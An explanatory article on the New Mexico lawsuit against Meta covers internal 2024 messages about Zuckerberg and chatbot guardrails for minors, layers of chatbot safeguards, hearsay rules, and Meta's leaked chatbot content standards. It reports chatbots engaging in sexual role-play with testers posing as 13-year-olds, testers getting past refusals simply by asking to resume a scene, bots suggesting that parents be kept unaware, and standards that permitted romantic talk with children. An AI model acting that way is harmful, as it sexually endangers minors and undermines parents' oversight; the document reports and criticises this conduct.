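# New Mexico v. Meta: the allegation that Mark Zuckerberg blocked chatbot guardrails for minors

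## The New Mexico lawsuit and Meta's AI characters

*State of New Mexico v. Meta Platforms* is a child-safety lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, brought in December 2023 against the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Internal Meta messages from early 2024 became public in the case on 26 January 2026. They concern AI companions, which are chatbots for ongoing personal conversation, including friendship or romance, rather than for tasks. The state says the messages show that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, overrode his safety staff and let minors use chatbots capable of romantic and sexual talk. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called this cherry-picking and said the same messages show Zuckerberg ordering limits, according to a Reuters story published by DZRH News as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

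### The complaint of December 2023

The case was originally about adults who use Facebook and Instagram to reach children. During 2023, investigators in Torrez's office opened decoy accounts in the names of invented children aged 14 and younger. One was Issa Bee, a 13-year-old. Her Facebook account, opened in August, drew more than 6,700 followers, most of them men between 18 and 40, as the Albuquerque Journal reported in *New Mexico attorney general sues Meta, alleging child exploitation*. Men sent her explicit photographs, and one offered her $5,000 a week. The investigators also invented a mother for her, whose profile hinted that she would traffic the girl. The mother's account reached Facebook's limit of 5,000 friends within three days.

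Torrez filed the complaint in Santa Fe on 5 December 2023. It called the two platforms "a breeding ground" for predators and alleged that users traded large volumes of child sexual abuse material there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Platforms Connects Children With Predators, New Mexico Says* (2023). The state alleged that the decoy accounts received sexually explicit images even when they had shown no interest in them, and that Meta failed to detect the fictional mother, according to Poritz's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* (2026).

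Meta responded in 2023 that it had disabled more than half a million accounts in a single month for breaking its child-safety rules. At the trial in February 2026, its lawyer Kevin Huff argued that the state's investigators had deliberately bypassed Facebook's safeguards, for instance by listing the decoy Issa Bee as an adult, the Albuquerque Journal reported. The objection has some force, because protections for minors depend largely on an account's stated age, and a decoy with an adult's birth date does not test them directly. Such a decoy tests whether Meta notices a child behind a false birth date, which is also a fair test of the company, and the same difficulty arises with chatbots.

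The complaint also relied on Meta's internal documents. *Meta's 'historical reluctance' to protect children on Instagram laid bare* (Ortutay, 2024) described passages first made public in January 2024. In a July 2020 chat, one employee asked what the company was doing about child grooming, and a colleague replied, "Somewhere between zero and negligible." Meta said the complaint used selective quotes and cherry-picked documents. Two years later, it gave much the same answer about the chatbot messages.

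Chatbots were not part of this, probably because of timing. The investigators were already running Issa Bee's account in August 2023. Meta began a public beta test of its first AI characters on 27 September, less than ten weeks before Torrez sued. The messages about Zuckerberg date from January to March 2024, after Torrez filed the suit.

The state obtained the chatbot messages through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. The messages fit the state's complaint, which challenged Meta's product decisions and public statements in general, because deciding who may use a chatbot is a product decision. But documents obtained in discovery do not automatically reach the jury. The other side can file a motion in limine, which asks the judge before trial to keep certain evidence or arguments from the jury. The messages became public one week before the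 trial opened, when such disputes are most pressing.

Even then they remained a small part of the case. The final judgment, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), has 201 numbered paragraphs, four of them about chatbots. Its caption lists Meta Platforms as the only defendant, although Torrez had originally sued Zuckerberg as well, as KANW noted in *New Mexico v. Meta civil trial over child exploitation*.

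### Why a jury heard one claim and a judge the other

Torrez brought three counts under the Unfair Practices Act, New Mexico's consumer-protection law, and a fourth alleging a public nuisance. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the state sued over how Meta designed its products and what it told people about them.

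Under the Unfair Practices Act, the state had to prove that Meta knowingly made false or misleading statements about the safety of its products. Telling parents that a chatbot is safe while knowing that it flirts with 15-year-olds might meet that test, but the flirting alone would not. Internal messages are therefore important evidence, because they can show what the company knew. The remedy is a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation.

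A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public, such as public health or safety. The usual examples are physical, such as a sewage plant that pollutes groundwater. Torrez invoked both New Mexico's nuisance statute, which requires that the defendant acted knowingly and without lawful authority, and the older common-law version, which requires neither. The remedy is abatement, meaning court-ordered steps to stop the nuisance and repair its effects. A court can order abatement only for harm that is ongoing or highly probable. A nuisance claim over a chatbot therefore depends on how it affects teenagers now and will probably affect them next, not on what Meta previously told their parents about it.

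This difference in remedies largely explains the split between jury and judge. In American courts, juries generally decide claims for money over past wrongs, while judges decide whether to order changes in future conduct. Such orders belong to equity, a body of law in which the judge fits the remedy to the case. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, compares the first kind of remedy to a fine for past misconduct and the second to paying for an environmental cleanup. Judge Bryan Biedscheid therefore held two trials. The jury heard the Unfair Practices Act claims in February and March 2026, and he heard the nuisance claim without a jury in May. He kept most of the nuisance evidence out of the first trial to avoid confusing the jurors, but drew on evidence from both trials for his own decision. Meta lost before the jury in March and before the judge in August.

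The chatbot messages recorded a private argument among executives. To decide whether Meta deceived the public, a jury had to connect that argument to something Meta had said publicly. The judge could consider the product itself without making that connection.

### The products and their launch dates

Meta's apps have two kinds of chatbot. The Meta AI assistant is general-purpose and provides information or pictures on request. AI characters, as Meta uses the term, are chatbots with personas, and unlike the assistant, they can serve as companions. Meta made some of the characters, and users made others with a tool called AI Studio.

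Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) announced the assistant, in beta and only in the United States, along with 28 of Meta's own characters, some of them played by celebrities such as Snoop Dogg. Axios' *Meta debuts new AI assistant and chatbots* (2023) reported the same launch on 27 September, with "more than two dozen" characters. On 29 July 2024, Meta began to open AI Studio to the American public (Meta, 2024). Anyone could create a character with a name, personality, tone, avatar and tagline, then keep it private, share it with friends or let strangers find it on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. People with popular Instagram accounts could also set up an AI version of themselves to answer fans' messages.

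According to *Meta AI*, Common Sense Media's product rating for parents, Meta's AI service was open to users aged 13 and over, and teenagers could talk to the assistant itself, to characters made by Meta, such as "Big sis Billie", or to characters made by other users.

In a January 2026 story carried by DZRH News, Reuters reported that Meta released the companions in early 2024, a date that matches neither of Meta's announcements. Reuters may have meant a wider release after the beta, or it may have taken the date from the messages, which show staff working on romantic chatbots that winter. Meta's announcements are a more reliable guide to the sequence. When the executives were arguing in early 2024, the company's own characters had been in public testing for some months, and the tool that would let any adult or teenager create a new one was still about half a year from its American launch.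 The messages about what adults should be allowed to create therefore probably concern a product that Meta could still have changed before the public saw it.

### Where a guardrail can sit

A guardrail is any rule, filter, age limit or control that restricts what a chatbot says or who may use it, so the claim that Zuckerberg blocked guardrails could be true of one and false of another. The state cites, among other evidence, one employee's account that he rejected parental controls, while Meta cites another employee's account that he wanted a limit on explicit conversation. Suppose a 15-year-old opens Instagram and starts a chat with a character whose creator wrote it as a devoted boyfriend. Several layers of guardrails could affect that chat.

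The deepest layer is the model, the trained software that produces the words. Developers can train it on examples in which it declines to flirt with a child, and this behaviour then carries over to every character that runs on the model, including the boyfriend. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta has promised to update its chatbots to avoid sexual conversations with minors. But training only makes the model more likely to decline. It may stop declining during a long conversation, or when the teenager presents the exchange as a story about two other people. The training also may not help if the model has no information that the user is 15. Developers look for such failures by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system break its rules to find the faults before users do. A tester would pose as the 15-year-old and try one approach after another. This method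 finds only the faults that somebody thinks to test for, and the company still has to fix them.

The persona's instructions come next, and the model reads them before the conversation starts. They give the character its name and manner, and Meta can add its own lines, such as one saying that the character must remain only a friend when the user is a teenager. That may well be enough for a character about cooking or homework. But the creator of the boyfriend character has written instructions that conflict with Meta's, and the model has to reconcile the two.

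An output filter is a separate program that checks each reply before it reaches the screen and blocks any that break the rules, whatever the persona calls for. It is good at catching explicit language but much worse at catching romance, because a declaration of love may contain no word that a filter would flag. A setting strict enough to stop it would also disrupt a good deal of ordinary conversation for adults. This matters for reading the 2024 messages, because even a perfectly enforced ban on explicit talk with younger teenagers would still let a chatbot play the boyfriend of a 15-year-old.

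An age gate is meant to keep teenagers out altogether. Instagram closed AI Studio to minors after Wall Street Journal investigations of the user-made characters. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* reports that testers who opened it from accounts with under-18 birth dates got an error message. This is the most reliable guardrail for teenagers who gave their real age, because the conversation never starts, but it doesn't stop those who entered a false birth date.

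Age prediction is meant to close that gap. The software estimates from a user's activity whether an account belongs to a minor, regardless of the age the user stated. When Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to characters, it relied on both birth dates and age prediction to identify them. The software misclassifies some adults as minors and some minors as adults. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that users near 18 generate plenty of data for such software, while those near 13 generate little, and that federal privacy law restricts the data on which Meta could train a better model for the youngest group. A 15-year-old falls somewhere in between. Age prediction also supports the other layers, because a stricter filter for minors is of little use unless the system can identify which users are minors.

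The last measure is an off switch for parents. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) announced that Meta would let parents turn off their teenager's one-on-one chats with all AI characters, or block particular characters, and see what topics came up. A parent who turned off the chats would end the boyfriend chat whether or not the filters worked. But this depends on the parent knowing that the characters exist and looking for the setting, and on the teenager not having a second account. Fortune (2025) reported that parents could not turn off the Meta AI assistant. Parents would also see only topics, not full chats.

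## Early 2024: what the internal messages say about Zuckerberg's decisions

The state's January 2026 filing quotes emails and chat messages by Meta employees. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents it cites, according to a Reuters story carried by DZRH News. He also took no part in the exchanges, which were between safety teams and the leaders of Meta's platforms, according to Creative Collaboration's *Court documents show Meta safety teams sent warnings about romantic AI conversations* (2026), a repost of a Mashable report. The messages therefore contain only other people's accounts of what he decided, and some of those people were closer to him than others.

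### The messages in date order

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would create "U18 romantic AI's for adults", saying it was not "advisable or defensible" to make and market it. An adult would carry on a romance with a chatbot that had the persona of someone under 18 ("U18"). Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, replied that safety staff should push to stop adults from creating these companions because "it sexualizes minors".

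Neither Sinha nor Davis mentions Zuckerberg in the passages that Reuters quoted. The exchange matters because it shows that two senior safety executives had objected in writing before the first known report of Zuckerberg's view. The subject of their exchange is less certain. Mashable reported that they agreed companions need safeguards against sexually explicit interactions by users under 18. Reuters' quotations all concern what adults could create, which supports a narrower reading. Either Mashable's reporter took "U18" to mean the users, or the exchange also covered teenage users in a part that Reuters left out.

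The first report of Zuckerberg's view is a February 2024 message from an employee whose name does not appear in the public version. According to Reuters, the employee said Zuckerberg wanted to block companions from having sexually "explicit" conversations with at least younger teens, and to block adults from interacting with "U18 AIs for romance purposes". The employee may have heard this from Zuckerberg or from someone who had spoken to him. The limit on under-18 personas is close to what Sinha and Davis had asked for a month earlier. Their objection may have persuaded him, or he may already have held the same view.

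According to a meeting summary dated 20 February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to frame the "narrative" around "general principles of choice and non-censorship", to be "less restrictive than proposed", and to "allow adults to engage in racier conversation on topics like sex".

This meeting summary is probably the best evidence of Zuckerberg's views in the filing, because such summaries usually go to colleagues who attended the meeting or have to act on it, and they would notice a serious mistake about the chief executive's position. But Reuters did not name the writer or say who was in the room, and the published phrases are fragments. The word "narrative" suggests that at that point he was discussing how Meta should explain its policy, not deciding what the chatbots may do. The most damaging phrase, "less restrictive than proposed", refers to a proposal that Reuters did not describe. He was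 loosening a protection for children if the safety staff had proposed to keep romance away from all teenagers, but not if they had proposed to stop adults from discussing sex with a chatbot. The summary's words about adults slightly favour the more innocent reading, though a single proposal could easily have covered both groups.

The employee's February message might even be an account of the same meeting. If so, the two documents would be consistent, together describing a decision to keep two limits and relax other things, but they would count as only one piece of evidence.

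In March 2024, two employees discussed parental controls. One wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but that "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision". GenAI is generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and its leadership presumably means the managers in charge of those products. Reuters summarised the exchange as stating that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls. But in the sentence Reuters quoted, the employee was repeating the managers' claim that the decision was Zuckerberg's.

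Managers who want to end an argument with safety staff have a motive to claim the chief executive's backing. Meta's managers may also have applied a general instruction from Zuckerberg, such as the one to be less restrictive, to a question nobody had asked him. But inventing a decision by him would have been risky, because senior colleagues could ask him about it. The managers' accounts seem more likely to be honest, though perhaps imprecise, than false.

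In the same exchange, according to Reuters, the employees wrote that staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that would be open to users under 18. Reuters did not attribute that project to Zuckerberg.

The filing also includes an email from Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was Meta's head of global policy until early 2025. Reuters gave no date for it. Clegg thought Meta's approach to sexualised companions was unwise, and he worried that teenagers could come to use them mainly for sexual interactions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", he asked, adding that a backlash from society was inevitable. The quoted sentence is more about Meta's reputation than harm to teenagers, and it does not mention Zuckerberg's view. The email is useful to the state because Clegg was not on the safety staff, so Meta cannot attribute the objections to one cautious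 department.

Sinha, Davis and Clegg did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

### Six decisions that the headlines merged

News outlets drew different claims from the same messages. Reuters reported in its headline that Zuckerberg had blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors. The Guardian published nearly the same text, but its headline, *Meta allowed minors access to sex-talking chatbots despite staff concerns, lawsuit alleges* (2026), named Meta instead of Zuckerberg. Engadget focused on one decision in *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* and noted directly below the headline that he had not wanted minors to have explicit conversations. The messages concern at least six decisions, and Zuckerberg did not take the same side on all of them.

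| Decision | What staff wanted | What Zuckerberg reportedly decided | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether minors may use companions at all | Some objected to building romantic companions; no quoted message asks Meta to keep minors out | Accepted that they would | Inference from his reported views on what teenagers' chatbots could do |
| Romantic talk with minors | Clegg objected to sexualised companions; no quoted proposal deals with romance alone | Unknown | No quoted message reports a decision by him |
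| Explicit talk with minors | Safeguards, according to Mashable | No explicit talk with at least younger teens | One employee's message, at least second-hand |
| Adults' romances with under-18 personas | A ban on creating them | A ban on interacting with them | The same employee's message |
| An off switch for parents | Yes; they "pushed hard" | No | An employee's report of what managers said |
| Racier talk for adults | Apparently something stricter | Yes | A meeting summary by an unnamed writer |

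Reuters opened its story by reporting that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to the companions, but none of the passages it quoted shows him doing so. The inference is still reasonable, because a limit that covers only some teenagers makes sense only if teenagers will use the product. The idea of shutting minors out would not have been new to Meta either. In a 2025 letter urging the company to keep minors away from its chatbots, Senator Edward Markey recalled warning it in 2023 about the dangers to them. It is harder to show that Zuckerberg overruled his staff on access, because no employee Reuters quoted had asked for minors to be shut out.

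The limit on explicit talk may not have covered all minors. Reuters' paraphrase applies it to "at least younger" teenagers, and those words may not be the employee's own. They could mean that Zuckerberg wanted the ban for younger teenagers and was content to leave it off for older ones, or that he had been clear about the younger group and the employee was unsure about the rest. The published passages give no age cutoff for "younger". On the first reading, Zuckerberg left 17-year-olds without this protection, although they are also minors.

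A ban on explicit talk would not cover romance. The filing's evidence on romance is the March remark about "Romance AI chatbots" and Clegg's worry, neither of which describes a decision by Zuckerberg. Meta's written chatbot rules, which Reuters revealed in August 2025, permitted romantic conversation with children, so someone at Meta had decided to allow it. Meta later called that passage an error. It remains unknown whether anyone ever asked Zuckerberg about it.

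On adults and under-18 personas, by contrast, he and his safety staff reportedly agreed. If anything, his limit went further than Davis's, because she wanted to stop adults from creating such companions, while his reported rule would also have stopped an adult from having a romantic exchange with one that somebody else had made. This is awkward for the state, because it is the only point in the quoted messages where senior safety staff made a specific recommendation under their own names, and he seems to have accepted it. His order does not show that Meta enforced the limit, however, and the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots included sexualised underage characters.

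In March 2024, Meta staff asked for a parental switch that was apparently broader than the one Meta later promised. The employee wrote of turning GenAI off, which on its face includes both the Meta AI assistant and AI characters, while the promised switch left the assistant on. Almost two years after the exchange, Meta was still developing the promised controls.

### The state's inference and Meta's reply

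The state concluded that "Meta, driven by Zuckerberg, rejected the recommendations of its integrity staff" and failed to impose reasonable guardrails against sexually exploitative conversations with children. Integrity staff are the employees responsible for safety and for preventing abuse of Meta's products. The state attributes the rejection to Meta, so its claim is somewhat weaker than Reuters' headline, since Zuckerberg could have driven the company's approach without personally turning down each proposal.

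The messages support the state's case better together than individually. Staff responsible for foreseeing harm to children objected in writing, and the head of global policy also had doubts. Zuckerberg was involved in the decisions himself, and reportedly held views detailed enough to separate younger teenagers from older ones. He gave instructions to loosen the restrictions others had proposed, and when staff asked for a switch that parents could use, managers cited his decision in refusing. Meanwhile, colleagues were building romantic chatbots for under-18s. A chief executive who is this closely involved and asks for fewer restrictions bears responsibility for the missing protections, even if he never ruled on romance with a 15-year-old, because leaving that question open also had consequences.

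The Wall Street Journal's April 2025 investigation gives the filing some outside support. It had already reported that Zuckerberg wanted looser restrictions on the chatbots, as Engadget recalled, though a spokesperson denied that Meta had overlooked protections for children and teenagers. The newspaper may have relied on some of the same employees, so its report is not necessarily independent confirmation. Zuckerberg also described a similar attitude in a deposition recorded in 2025, when discussing cosmetic filters, which change how people look in pictures. He said he cared about "not cracking down on the ways that people can express themselves", the San Mateo Daily Journal reported, and that critics' anecdotes had not convinced him that the filters would do harm. This testimony makes the meeting summary easier to believe, but it is not evidence that he refused parental controls.

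Stone, speaking for Meta, accused the state of cherry-picking. He also said that "even these select documents" show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create under-18 ones for romance. This second point is a better defence than it may sound, because the state had obtained Meta's internal records and could choose the worst of them, and its selection still includes an account of Zuckerberg ordering limits on two of the most objectionable uses. He reportedly asked for racier conversation only for adults. If he had written an order to let chatbots flirt with children, the state would presumably have quoted it.

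Stone's wording is still generous to Zuckerberg. "Younger users" sounds like all minors, but the message, as Reuters described it, guaranteed protection only to younger teens. Stone also said the documents "clearly" show Zuckerberg giving this direction, but the evidence is one unnamed employee's account of what Zuckerberg believed. Earlier, in August 2025, Meta had no comment on Zuckerberg's chatbot directives, according to a Reuters passage that Common Dreams quoted. If a second-hand message can prove that he ordered limits, the March message also deserves some weight, though less, because it was relayed through more people.

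Neither of Stone's statements addresses the parental switch. A Meta representative told Engadget that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram, and that the company had announced further controls in October 2025. Seeing that a chat took place does not let parents stop it, and controls announced in 2025 do not explain what Zuckerberg decided in 2024. The representative did not deny that he had rejected the controls. Meta has the complete documents and could have answered the charge about February by publishing the proposal that he wanted to relax.

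The argument for "choice and non-censorship" is a serious one. Adults may lawfully read, write and talk about sex, and a private conversation with a chatbot involves no other person who could be hurt. A company that forbids the subject imposes its managers' taste on a huge number of people, and its filters will also block questions about contraception and much ordinary fiction. Even a teenager who asks about sex may be better off with a careful answer than a refusal. Safety staff are blamed for scandals but seldom for blocking conversations, so they have less reason than a chief executive to consider these drawbacks.

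The argument works much better for adults than for minors. A chatbot's replies are Meta's own product, so when the company declines to write a love scene for a 14-year-old, it is mostly restricting itself. Teenagers who entered a false birth date also get whatever the chatbot allows adults. The principle also does little to justify refusing a parental switch, which takes nothing away from adults and gives parents a new choice. Someone who believed in choice might have been expected to favour it. Zuckerberg, or the managers who cited him, may have had other reasons, such as teenagers' privacy from their parents, the engineering work, or the loss of users, but the published messages contain no reason for refusing it.

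"Blocked" therefore fits the parental switch best, because staff asked for that guardrail and the managers who refused it cited Zuckerberg. The word may also fit whatever restrictions he relaxed on 20 February, but nobody outside the case can tell whether those protected children without seeing the proposal. It does not fit the two limits he reportedly ordered. It would have been more careful to write in the headline that Zuckerberg reportedly refused an off switch for parents and wanted looser rules than his staff had proposed.

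### How a court treats employees' statements

The rule against hearsay is an obstacle to using messages like these in court. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that one side offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot question the person who made it. An employee's message about what the chief executive decided seems to be a clear example.

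But under *Rule 801* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a statement is not hearsay if a party's employee made it during the employment, on a matter within the scope of the job, and the opponent offers it against that party. New Mexico's rule, *N.M. R. Evid. 11-801*, follows the federal model, and a 2012 amendment brought its wording into line. This exclusion covers messages between colleagues as well as statements to outsiders, according to the treatise section *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions*. Sinha's objection easily fits, because Sinha's job was to judge whether products were safe for children.

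The March message is harder because it contains statements inside a statement, and each layer has to qualify separately. Each might, since every speaker appears to have worked for Meta. The state would still have to show who the managers were and that their work included parental controls, because under the New Mexico rule a statement does not by itself prove the speaker's employment or its scope. Personnel records could probably supply that proof. The missing name on the February message is also less of an obstacle for the lawyers than for the public, because the lawyers may well know who wrote it.

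This exclusion lets the state use a Meta employee's words against Meta, but it does not let Meta introduce its own employee's account of Zuckerberg ordering limits. Meta would need another basis, such as the principle of completeness, which is roughly how a court deals with a complaint of cherry-picking. This principle allows a party to introduce the rest of a document, or a related one, when the opponent has used only a part and fairness requires the whole.

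Using such messages against Zuckerberg personally would have been harder. According to the treatise, courts only sometimes admit one employee's statement against another, and only if the other employee supervises the speaker's work. This no longer mattered by the end of the case because Meta was the only defendant. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court mentioned neither Zuckerberg nor the 2024 messages in its findings of fact. A claim against the company does not require proof that he made the decision. Sinha and Davis knew of the risks, and their messages could help to show what Meta knew, whether or not the managers quoted him correctly.

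A message admitted as evidence may still be untrue, and Meta could challenge it. Under *N.M. R. Evid. 11-806*, Meta could attack the credibility of an employee whose statement the state had used, for instance by showing that the same person wrote something inconsistent at another time. It could also call that employee as a witness and ask questions as if on cross-examination. The obvious questions are what the managers had actually said about Zuckerberg and whether they had heard it from him. The most useful witness would be Zuckerberg. His testimony in the parallel California lawsuits over features such as infinite scroll was never likely to help, though. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) advised readers not to expect lawyers there to question him about chatbots.

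## April to September 2025: what Meta's chatbots did and what its rules allowed

The early 2024 messages show what Meta's executives wanted from AI companions, but not how the chatbots behaved once teenagers could use them. In 2025, reporters and child-safety testers tried the chatbots, and one reporter obtained the rules Meta's staff had written for the chatbots.

### The Wall Street Journal's test conversations

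The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (26 April 2025) reported the first large test of the chatbots. The newspaper had learned of safety concerns inside Meta from people familiar with them, and its testers held hundreds of conversations with the chatbots, starting in January. They tested the Meta AI assistant, including versions with the licensed voices of celebrities such as John Cena and Kristen Bell, and a wide range of user-made characters. Some testers used Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and some began the chat by giving an age and school grade. Others posed as adults and talked to characters that portrayed minors.

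Both the assistant and the user-made characters took part in sexual role-play with supposed minors, and sometimes escalated it. The assistant often refused at first or steered the story to something innocent, such as building a snowman, but testers could regularly get around this just by asking to return to the earlier scene. The assistant failed in this way even when it had the user's age, which it routinely worked into the story, along with plans to keep the parents from finding out.

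The Journal also reviewed user-made characters that Meta recommended as "popular". The vast majority took part in sexual scenarios with adults, and some of these characters portrayed children. One presented itself as a 12-year-old boy and accepted a romance with a user who said he was a man. Another, playing a high-school student, suggested meeting a reporter in Oakland at a real café within six blocks of him. It continued the romance after he said he was 43.

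Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative of how most people use AI companions. A spokesman said the scenario was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". This is a reasonable objection to any claim about how often such conversations happen. The Journal gave no failure rate, so its article doesn't show how many real 13-year-olds had the same experience. It also reported that the chatbots were not yet hugely popular among Meta's three billion users.

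The objection is much weaker as a defence of the guardrails. The Journal compared its methods to red teaming, which is contrived by design, and asking a chatbot to return to an earlier scene takes no skill. A Meta employee had also written in an internal note that, in several red-teaming examples, the assistant broke its rules "within a few prompts" even after the user had given an age of 13. Romance was also a common use of the product. According to people familiar with the work, users mainly sought companionship from Meta's AI personas, often with romantic overtones, although product staff had tried to interest them in holiday planning and homework.

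After the Journal shared its findings, Meta gave accounts registered to teenagers a separate version of the assistant that refused to go beyond kissing. It also sharply reduced explicit conversation in the celebrity voices. But in the days before publication, the assistant still often took part in sexual role-play with users who said they were underage. This would happen if the new version depended only on the registered age, not on what the user typed. Some characters that had portrayed minors now described themselves as "ageless", though not consistently.

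### Zuckerberg's part, according to the Journal

The Journal traced the looser rules to Defcon, a hacker conference, in 2023. In a competition there to make companies' chatbots misbehave, Meta's was much harder to manipulate than its rivals', and also duller. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset that the team was being too cautious. According to people familiar with the episode, Meta responded by loosening several limits, and it made an exception to its ban on explicit content for romantic role-play. It went ahead even though staff warned that the exception would give adults access to sexualised underage personas and give minors access to chatbots that would role-play sex with them.

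In autumn 2024 Zuckerberg criticised managers for moving too slowly on humanlike features and asked why the chatbots needed such strict guardrails. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he said, according to employees familiar with his remarks.

Once the question of romance for adults was settled, safety staff lobbied for narrower changes that would stop AI personas from impersonating minors and keep underage users away from chatbots capable of sexual role-play. Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to open companions only to older teenagers. After a long campaign that drew in more senior executives, he agreed in late 2024 to bar accounts registered to teenagers from user-made characters. The Journal attributed this account to employees and documents from the time. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

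The Journal reported that employees asked Meta to shut minors out, and that Zuckerberg refused and then partly changed his mind. No employee makes that request in the quoted 2024 messages. The Journal's sources are anonymous and its article does not reproduce the documents, but on the question of access its account is stronger evidence than anything in those messages. It is also consistent with the February 2024 report that Zuckerberg wanted to limit what companions said to younger teenagers.

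The same article noted that Meta's guide for parents described its AI tools as "available to everyone" and did not mention companionship or romantic role-play. This public statement could be compared with the private argument, and the omission was potentially useful to New Mexico's consumer-protection claims.

### The leaked rules

On August 14, Jeff Horwitz, who had written the Journal's article and since moved to Reuters, published the contents of an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It was more than 200 pages long and covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Horwitz reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic.

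The standards defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. An acceptable reply was one that a reviewer should not mark as a violation, though it was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

Many of the rules paired a user's request with examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies. In the best-known example, if a user asked for a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift, the chatbot could deflect the request with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. The picture the user presumably wanted was labelled unacceptable, and TechRadar's *Meta’s AI chatbot guidelines leak raises questions about child safety* describes the two versions as appearing side by side. For the request "kids fighting", a boy punching a girl was acceptable, but a realistic image of one girl impaling another was not. Such pairs are easier to apply than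 an abstract rule about violence, but whoever writes them has to decide in advance exactly how much violence to allow.

eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* reports that the standards had a section on users who describe themselves as children. It allowed chatbots "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child in terms that showed the child was attractive. One sample reply admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules did not allow chatbots to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

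So the rules permitted romance at any age, and the published limit on sexual description, as worded, protected only children under 13. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company's policies prohibited content that sexualises children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors, which would also cover older teenagers. But the distinction between admiring a child's body and desiring it is hard for a reviewer working through a queue to apply, and harder still for a model.

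The rules discussed eight-year-olds even though Meta's AI service was officially for users aged 13 and over, a contradiction Markey pointed out in his September letter. The writers of the rules may have assumed that younger children get onto the apps with false birth dates, which is true, but that makes the permission harder to excuse.

Stone called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its prohibitions inconsistently. Meta removed the passages on flirtation and romantic role-play with children after Reuters sent its questions that month. It had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to provide the updated document. It also kept the provisions for romantic role-play with adults, according to a companion Reuters story carried by RNZ (2025).

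The explanation that this was an error is plausible for a single bad example, which could get through several departments because people sign off on 200-page documents without reading every entry. It is harder to believe for a general permission with sample replies and a separate limit for children under 13, because somebody had thought about where the line should go. Current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots told Reuters that the policies reflected Meta's emphasis on boosting engagement. That also points to a deliberate choice, though none of them is reported to have said who wrote the passages.

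### How written rules change a chatbot's behaviour

Rules like these affect a chatbot's behaviour through the people who train and check it. The chatbot does not consult the rules during a conversation. Meta has not published a full account of how it used the standards, but the industry's usual methods are well known.

Suppose a user says she is 14 and writes something flirtatious. During training, the model produces one reply that flirts back and another that is friendly but changes the subject. A contractor compares them, using the standards as a guide. If the standards class flirting with a child as unacceptable, the contractor has to reject the flirtatious reply, however charming it is. If they class it as acceptable, the contractor chooses on other grounds, such as which reply is warmer or more likely to keep the conversation going, and may well pick the flirtatious one.

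Developers collect very large numbers of these judgments and adjust the model to produce more of what reviewers preferred. The model also generalises from them, so a few hundred approved examples of mild romance can make it more romantic in situations that no example covered, including ones where the rules would have forbidden it. This is one reason why permitting romance can weaken a ban on sex, even though the two rules look separate.

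The standards can also affect what testers count as a fault. If a red team gets a chatbot to flirt with a tester posing as a 14-year-old, that is a violation only if the rules prohibit it. Otherwise the tester has no reason to report it. Markey asked Meta whether its red teams had access to the standards and whether the company used them in that work. The standards can affect output filters in the same way, because developers usually train filters on examples that people have labelled according to the company's policy.

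Willison, in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, called rules like Meta's some of the best documentation of how such systems can be expected to behave, and regretted that companies keep them confidential. But such rules don't guarantee how a chatbot will behave. Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with the Journal's testers, who used accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Stone said Meta's policies prohibited this. Poor training or the exception for romantic role-play that the Journal described could explain it, but it is difficult to tell which from outside the company.

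### The rules and the limits Zuckerberg reportedly wanted

In February 2024, Zuckerberg reportedly wanted racier conversation for adults, but no explicit talk with at least younger teenagers and no romances between adults and under-18 personas. The leaked standards and the 2025 tests are evidence of how much of this Meta put into practice.

Of Zuckerberg's reported wishes, the one for adults best matches Meta's rules. The exception for romantic role-play gave adults what he reportedly asked for, and Meta kept that exception after the scandal.

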